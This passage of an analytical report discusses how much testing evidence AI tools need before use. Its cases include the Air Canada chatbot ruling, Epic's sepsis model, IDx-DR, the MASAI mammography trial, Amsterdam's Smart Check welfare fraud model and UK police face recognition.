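Human performance is the best starting point for the retailer's error limit, because the tool replaces work its staff already do at a known cost. A quick sample test is the weakest basis. If the retailer tries the tool on 50 emails, finds an 8 per cent error rate and sets the limit at 10 per cent, it has based the limit on how the tool performs instead of how many errors it can tolerate.

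IMDA also allows an organisation to relax a threshold after testing if it has a good reason, such as a new safeguard that makes errors less harmful. The organisation should then test the tool and the safeguard together. Otherwise it can turn any failed test into a pass by promising to add a reviewer. Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages when nobody knows the right threshold, which suits the email tool because its early mistakes do little harm.

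Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, is close to an application-specific standard. As IMDA describes it, Litmus has 1,600 prompts that try to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers from a chatbot, and a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe responses. A chatbot could give up to 80 bad answers and still pass, but the prompts are harder than most users' questions, so bad answers would probably be less frequent in ordinary use. A single failure of the most serious kind, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. Agencies can adjust the pass mark to their own use, so a pass means little unless the agency also reports the mark it chose.

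### When a harmless-looking chatbot costs customers money

Mistakes by customer service chatbots can be costly, even though the chatbots often look low-stakes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and later applied for the difference. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel.

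In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

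The chatbot met some of the conditions for limited testing. Most questions to an airline concern a bounded set of topics, anyone could have checked this answer against the published policy, and the loss was only hundreds of dollars. But the chatbot didn't meet the condition that people notice errors and can undo them in time. An employee who receives a misrouted email can see that it belongs elsewhere, but this customer had asked the chatbot because they didn't know the policy. The airline learned of the error only after the customer had paid and flown.

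A routine test might have missed the problem. In the Singapore pilot's report, a contributor from the accounting firm PwC gives the example of checking that a public chatbot makes no commercial commitments. A grader applying that rule could have passed the answer to Moffatt, because it described a refund policy and didn't offer a special deal. Testers could do better by listing every policy on which a wrong answer could cost a customer money, asking about each in several ways, and comparing the answers with the published rules. The tribunal's decision doesn't explain how the chatbot worked or how often it gave this answer, so we can't tell how large a test would have been needed to catch the error.

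The airline could also have made its chatbot's errors easier to see and undo by promising to honour whatever the chatbot told customers. Moffatt would have got the refund, and each claim would have alerted the airline to a wrong answer. Paying for these mistakes would also have given the airline a good reason to test more carefully. A furniture retailer that adds a chatbot to its website should make the same promise about refunds and delivery charges, or limit the chatbot to showing customers the relevant page.

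## Health uses: what stronger evidence consists of

Medical tools need stronger evidence than customer service tools because a hospital can't undo a death, whereas an airline can refund a customer whom its chatbot misled. Much of that evidence has to come from different kinds of study, because running the same test on more cases doesn't show whether a tool helps patients. A tool can be accurate on 100,000 old records and still be useless if staff ignore it or already know what it tells them.

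### Five steps of clinical evidence

Developers and hospitals usually study a medical AI tool in roughly this order, from the cheapest step to the most expensive:

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | The developer runs the tool on old records like those used to build it | Whether the tool has found a useful pattern | Whether the pattern holds elsewhere |
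| Records from other hospitals | Someone runs it on old records from places the developer didn't use | Whether accuracy survives different patients, equipment and habits | Whether live data arrive complete and in time |
| Silent running | The tool scores current patients, but staff don't see the scores | Accuracy and the number of alarms on today's patients | How staff will respond |
| Prospective study | Researchers write a plan, then enrol patients and follow it | Accuracy or safe operation in the real setting | Whether patients do better than they would have without the tool |
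| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Chance decides which patients or wards get the tool | Whether the tool improves health | Whether another version, or another hospital, would get the same result |

Silent running, or shadow mode, is often the best value of the five for a hospital because it uses the hospital's own patients.

*Transforming sepsis management* points out that results from past records depend heavily on how common the disease is in the data and how researchers define a case. Old records also contain clues that come too late to be useful. A model that treats an antibiotic order as a warning sign will look good on old records, but the doctor who placed the order usually suspects an infection already and will learn nothing new from the alert.

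### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

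In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly, or 7 per cent of the sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies of this first model, so one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's.

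Even a weak model can help if staff use it well. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, published a randomised trial in 2022 in which emergency staff and pharmacists received alerts from Epic's first model for about half of 598 patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of involving a pharmacist, but it measured their combined effect on treatment time, which an AUROC can't do.

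Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had just switched. The first version kept running silently, so the two could be compared directly. The second version did better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

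The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
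| Sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. The last row concerns patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The study excluded them because Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores until a blood count is available. Counting them as misses lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent, though some may have been so obviously ill that staff needed no alert.

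The study left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, including any the model also missed, because it counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff eventually took cultures and gave antibiotics. Staff also saw the second version's alerts, which may have led them to order more of the tests that define a case and so made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

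### A narrow diagnosis with pass marks set in advance

A much smaller study was enough for IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina that can cause blindness). Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to read the photographs.

In 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the pivotal trial, the main study behind the application for approval. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent centre graded them without seeing the system's results. The researchers had set pass marks in advance of 85 per cent for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects, and 82.5 per cent for specificity, the share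 of patients without it whom the system clears. Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease. Sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity was 90.7 per cent. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, the first it had allowed to make such a decision without a clinician interpreting the images.

The use was narrow enough for a study of this size. The system answered one question about one group of patients, using one kind of photograph, and an expert centre could provide a trustworthy answer for comparison. The disease usually develops slowly, so a later screening may still catch a case that the system misses. Doctors already knew that treating retinopathy can save sight. The trial therefore only had to show that the system finds the disease, whereas a sepsis alert helps only if someone responds in time.

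IDx-DR passed, but its true sensitivity could have been below the 85 per cent mark, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The furniture retailer's stricter rule for its email tool required the confidence bound itself to clear the limit. IDx-DR would have needed more patients or better results to pass under that rule. The pass marks were still valuable because nobody could lower them after seeing the data.

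### A trial with 100,000 women

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

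*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. Chance could only just explain the difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives figures of 6.4 and 5.0 for the full trial, a 29 per cent increase, and reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm.

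The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

The trial tested whether AI was not much worse, defined in advance as an increase in interval cancers of less than 20 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, and the trial passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are also compatible with an increase of 18 per cent, or about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A health service has to decide whether it would accept that risk in return for 44 per cent less reading.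 The worst case seems unlikely, because sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5 against 73.8 per cent, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

Even with more than 100,000 women, the comparison depends on about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. A trial large enough to compare deaths from breast cancer would take even longer, because most women with the disease survive for years.

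MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on old Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. Repeating a five-year trial for every update would leave hospitals permanently using old software. A comparison on stored images is a reasonable substitute when the update does the same job in the same screening workflow, as long as someone also checks the number of false alarms.

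### When patients use the tool themselves

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before or instead of seeing a doctor. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32 per cent of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. The person asking is part of the system, so a test of the model alone is incomplete.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, drawn from a set of ten. They asked participants what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted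 website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Compared with the control group | Worse | No significant difference |

Information was lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user left important details out of the first message. A relevant condition appeared in the models' replies in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their own answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a model in very similar words. Its advice to one was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

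Cheaper tests didn't predict these failures. Models scored above 80 per cent on some sets of medical exam questions, while people using the models scored below 20 per cent on the matching case. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results on each case were little or no help in predicting how real people would do.

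The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. They may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, so the measured size of the gap is out of date. The reason for testing with real users still applies, because even a better model depends on what the user tells it.

Newer studies give a mixed picture:

- In a trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention, which most patients don't.
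- Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which people were less uncertain and sought more appropriate care after using a dedicated symptom checker.
- Google offered 5,960 US adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's visit, in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). People using either of two specially designed versions felt better prepared than people using a basic one. No group went without AI, so the study can't show whether a chatbot is better than none.
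- Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds. By the zero-failure rule, 98 clean conversations support only the claim that fewer than about 3 per cent would need stopping.

None of these studies repeats Bean's comparison using a current general chatbot.

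A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, shows how much a test's format can matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the service recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. In reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) ran the original 60 cases through six leading models, changing the wording and the form of the answer but not the medical facts. It concludes that format affects the measured failure rate, but rejects the simple claim that natural conversation solves the problem. Both studies used written cases, so neither shows how often a real person with chest pain would stay at home.

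### How much evidence before approval?

Not every medical tool needs a trial like MASAI. A group of European clinicians, engineers, lawyers and regulators has proposed a score for deciding how much clinical study a tool needs before approval and how much can follow afterwards. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation*, published it in 2025. An assessor gives 1 to 3 points on each of four questions:

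| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output clearly linked to the condition, and can people check it? | Strong link, easy to check | Moderate link, hard to check | Weak link, impossible to check |
| How widely has someone validated the tool? | Broadly, on outside data | Narrowly, on outside data | Only on data like the training data |
| How serious is the situation? | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
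| What does the output do? | Informs | Drives a decision | Diagnoses or treats |

The last two answers add up to the clinical performance score, which ranges from 2 to 6. A tool needs extensive clinical study before approval if this score is at least 5, or if the score plus the validation points is at least 6. Other tools could reach the market with less evidence if the manufacturer keeps collecting data after release. At the maximum total of 12 points, the study before approval would probably have to include a randomised trial.

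The hospital's alert gets 3 points because sepsis is a critical condition, and 2 more because the alert drives a decision by sending someone to the bedside. Its clinical performance score is therefore 5, so it needs extensive study before approval, however well it did on other hospitals' records. IDx-DR also scores 5 if retinopathy counts as serious, because diagnosing earns more points than driving a decision.

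The separate limits avoid the main fault of Ali and colleagues' averaging matrix, because good validation can't cancel out a dangerous use. But a supplier can lower the clinical performance score to 4 just by saying that its alert "informs" staff, and with broad outside validation the alert then doesn't have to meet the stricter requirement. Rademakers and colleagues advise scoring the most critical use a tool might plausibly have, which would prevent this if assessors insist on it.

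A plan to have a person check the output does not improve a tool's score, because nobody can yet reliably show that such checks catch bad advice. This fits the experiments on reviewers. A tool does score better if its output is easy to check, for example if it outlines a tumour on the scan itself.

The proposal has no official status, does not cover large language models, and has yet to be scientifically evaluated. In a consultation with up to 33 experts, 80 per cent supported using a scoring system. The score helps a regulator choose the kind of study, but does not specify how many patients to study or what result to require.

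### Which tools the FDA checks

In the United States, the evidence a supplier must show depends first on whether its product is a medical device at all. The law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and a clinician must be able to review the reasons for a recommendation instead of relying on it. The boundary looks roughly like this:

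| Category | What puts a product there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wellness product | Low risk, with claims about general health and not about a disease | A watch that tracks sleep |
| Decision support outside device rules | A clinician can check the basis of the advice and has time to do so | Software that lists guideline treatments for high blood pressure |
| Medical device | It diagnoses or treats, or staff must act on it quickly | IDx-DR; most likely the sepsis alert |

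On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support. It will now not enforce device rules on some prediction software, even where those rules might apply, and it exempts some wearables that take measurements without piercing the skin, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). A product's claims and design still affect whether the FDA regulates it. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises wellness companies to avoid mentioning specific diseases, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use, which includes sepsis alerts, among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight.

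Lawyers disagree about how much FDA policy has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls it a significant shift, while Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes more flexibility in places but no wholesale revision. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment.

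The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. That guidance adopted international principles from which the CORE-MD score takes several definitions. The withdrawal does not affect European rules, but US developers have lost an official description of good clinical evidence.

The next dispute is over medical devices that use generative AI. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The discussion paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, much as the FDA's draft on drug decisions does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device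 Framework* (2026) supports this approach but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their products.

The providers have a good case for testing before sale, since a small clinic can't run a trial. But the four-site sepsis study shows that developers can't establish in advance how well a model will work in every hospital. For tools outside the device rules, the buyer may be the only party that checks the evidence.

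### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence can also harm patients. If MASAI's figures hold elsewhere, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 more cancers at screening with AI. A year's delay in adopting AI would probably harm some women, though fewer than 140, because some of those cancers would never have caused trouble. Rademakers and colleagues add that manufacturers may decide not to sell a useful tool in Europe if approval is too burdensome.

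Weak tools can also waste staff time. In the 2021 Michigan study, Epic's first model flagged roughly 6,100 stays in which the patient didn't have sepsis. If each alert had taken a nurse 15 minutes, nurses would have spent about 1,500 hours away from other patients. The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not already treated promptly. A bad tool can also keep a hospital from adopting a better one, because a hospital that already has a sepsis alert is less likely to look for another.

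The harm done by faulty diagnostic software is as easy to overlook as the harm done by delaying approval. When an alert fails to go off, the patient's death looks like any other death from sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first model for about three years before the Michigan figures appeared. People often say that regulators are too cautious because the victims of a bad approval are more visible than the victims of delay, but this is more true of drugs with unusual side effects. For diagnostic software, the argument doesn't favour either faster or slower approval.

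Hospitals can shorten the delay without lowering the standard of evidence. They can start silent running on the day the software is installed. Because hospitals rarely switch on a new system in every ward at once, they can also run a randomised trial at little extra cost, by choosing the order of the wards at random and comparing those that have the tool with those still waiting.

### The hospital's decision about its sepsis alert

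Suppose the hospital monitors 25,000 patients a year, of whom 500 develop sepsis. Nurses' routine checks catch 400 of those cases in time. The supplier offers an alert that caught 60 per cent of cases at other hospitals.

This alert alone cannot meet a tolerated miss rate of 1 or 5 per cent. The hospital needs to know how many patients the alert would catch in time, out of the 100 whom nurses catch late, and how many false alarms it would raise. The published results allow a wide range of answers. If the alert catches 50 of the 100 and wrongly flags 4 per cent of patients without sepsis, it raises 980 false alarms a year. At 15 minutes each, that is about five hours of work for each additional patient caught in time. If it catches only 10 and wrongly flags 17 per cent, as at Michigan, the work rises to about 104 hours per patient.

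Running the alert silently for six months would show which case applies. In that time, the hospital can expect about 250 patients with sepsis, including about 50 whom the nurses catch late. It decides in advance that the results must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the alert catches at least 30 per cent of late cases. To pass, the alert must catch at least 21 of the 50. An alert whose true catch rate is half would pass about 90 per cent of the time. Doctors should decide who had sepsis by reviewing records, including those of a random sample of patients who were not treated for sepsis and whom the alert never flagged.

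Next, the hospital switches the alert on ward by ward in random order while nurses continue their own checks. It compares how quickly patients with sepsis get antibiotics, and how many patients without sepsis get them unnecessarily.

The hospital can't find out by itself whether the alert saves lives. About 10 per cent of the patients with sepsis in the four-site study died in hospital. A simple randomised trial needs about 6,400 patients with sepsis to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in that death rate from 10 to 8 per cent. This hospital would take 13 years to treat that many, but 13 similar hospitals could do so in one year. Randomising whole wards would require more patients, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

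| Stage | Pass mark, set in advance | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's evidence | Accurate in live use at several other hospitals | Silent running |
| Silent running, six months | At least 21 of 50 late cases caught; no more than 500 false alarms | Switching on the alert in some wards |
| Rollout in random order | Faster antibiotics, without a marked rise in unnecessary ones | Using the alert in every ward, alongside nurses' checks |
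| Trial shared with other hospitals | Fewer deaths from sepsis | Recommending the alert to hospitals that don't have it |

If the alert passes the first three stages, the hospital can reasonably keep it as an extra prompt while the shared trial continues. It should not drop the nurses' checks to save money, because the alert alone would catch about 300 of the 500 patients, and the nurses already catch 400.

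## Uses that affect fundamental rights

While a hospital can judge its sepsis alert mainly by whether patients do better, a benefits agency can't judge its fraud tool by whether it saves money, because applicants have rights that the agency must respect however much it saves. Even a low average error rate may not be enough, because the errors may fall mostly on one group and the people affected may be unable to contest them. For example, an applicant who gets a letter demanding bank statements usually doesn't know that software flagged their case, or why.

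A use can also be unlawful no matter how accurate the software is. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. Computer Weekly reports that the force had not properly assessed the data protection risks or considered how the technology might discriminate.

Tests can show a violation more easily than they can rule one out. Evidence that a tool selects people because of their nationality may be enough to reject it. Showing that it treats everyone fairly would require evidence for every group and combination of groups, and an agency would still need a legal basis for using it. A gap between groups doesn't always prove a violation, because EU law can allow a practice that indirectly disadvantages one group if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

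### Most flagged applicants are honest

Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 benefit applications are fraudulent. An agency's tool flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent applications (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of the honest ones unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

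Of the 1,140 flagged applicants, 160 are frauds and 980 are honest. Checking 1,140 randomly chosen applicants would find only about 23 frauds, so the tool does help find fraud. But a caseworker who assumes a flagged applicant is guilty will be wrong 86 per cent of the time.

Catching all 200 frauds would hardly change this, since 83 per cent of flagged applicants would still be honest. When fraud is rare, specificity matters much more. At a specificity of 98.4 per cent, about half of the flagged applicants would be honest.

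The harm from the 980 mistakes depends on what happens after a flag. An applicant may never notice if a caseworker spends two minutes rereading the form, but if the agency stops payments, 980 honest households lose their income so that it can catch 160 dishonest ones.

### Why a tool can't be fair by every measure

Suppose the tool is equally accurate for two groups of 1,000 applicants, but one group has a higher base rate of fraud, meaning that a larger share of its applicants commit fraud.

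| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 1% |
| Frauds flagged | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 7% |

Honest people in both groups have the same 10 per cent chance of being flagged, but a flag is less reliable in group B. To make flags equally reliable while still catching eight frauds in group B, the tool could flag only 19 honest people there. An honest person in group A would then be about five times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

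The conflict follows from the formula for the odds that a flag is right:

(sensitivity / false positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate)).

The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the tool flags. If two groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate but different base rates of dishonesty, the odds that a flagged person is dishonest must differ between them. The exceptions, such as a tool that never flags an honest person, are of little practical use.

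The agency therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most. The false positive rate is probably the best starting point for a fraud tool because it measures an honest person's risk of becoming a suspect. The agency should also doubt its base rates, because they partly reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to build a fair fraud detection tool, after several scandals over such software in the Netherlands. In one, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that dual nationality had been one of the risk indicators, and that a court found that a separate fraud detection programme, SyRI, violated human rights.

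Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would score welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the preparations. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

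The city had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people whom it flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group whom it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
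| Share of people with sound applications whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures and against Dutch applicants on the second measure. The figures imply different base rates, with about 47 per cent of Dutch cases and 60 per cent of non-Dutch cases labelled as worth investigating.

Amsterdam chose the third measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That measure can hide unequal risks if base rates differ a lot between groups. Suppose half of the first group's applications are sound and all of the second group's are. If the tool wrongly flags 10 per cent of each group, a person with a sound application has a 20 per cent risk of being wrongly flagged in the first group and a 10 per cent risk in the second.

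In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. For comparison, the city also measured how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged people, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

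The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the cases not worth investigating. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

The city's data protection officer, a data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city dropped age and some other variables in response. In March 2022 the Participation Council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the tool affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

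The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. In its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city described a human rights assessment, staff training against over-reliance on the model, and several human checks before any decision. It also claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing cases to investigate.

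Neither claim proved true for the nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. The model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked.

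The excess of investigations probably arose because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of all applicants. A higher threshold for flagging applicants might have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in six even if there were no real difference.

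The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but he acknowledged the city couldn't "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 the responsible official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later explained that such a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

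Stopping was the right decision even if the bias was partly chance, because the model had failed at its main task of reducing needless investigations. But the city went back to using caseworkers, whom it had found to be biased in its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. Rejecting a biased tool doesn't help applicants if nobody corrects the biased process it was meant to replace.

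More tests would not have answered every objection. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that correcting the bias against migrants in general could leave a bias against migrant women. Sorting applicants by gender, nationality, parenthood and four age bands gives 32 groups with about 50 pilot applications in each, which is far too few to rule out a serious bias. De Zwart also questioned whether the city should judge people by data on past behaviour at all, and measuring error rates cannot settle that question.

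### Face recognition in UK policing

British police use face recognition to compare a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores each custody photograph for similarity. If the police set a threshold, the software returns only the photographs that score above it.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested facial recognition software on photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 images with equal numbers from six groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not, so any match in the second set was false.

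| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
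| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate averaged 2.7 per cent, but the rate for Black women was about 100 times that for white women. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removed most of the false matches and lowered the correct match rate by only 1.6 percentage points. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98 per cent of the Asian people it searched for, compared with 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people.

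The laboratory counts a system as equitable if performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people affected. The second condition is too generous on its own because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference. The test included only 60 Black women. Even with no false matches among them at 0.90, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that fewer than about 5 per cent of Black women would have a false match in such a test.

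A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. The risk therefore also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated the results as if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, using a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up about 1 per cent of arrests but 9 per cent of the false top matches, while White men made up 69 per cent of arrests and 29 per cent of the false top matches.

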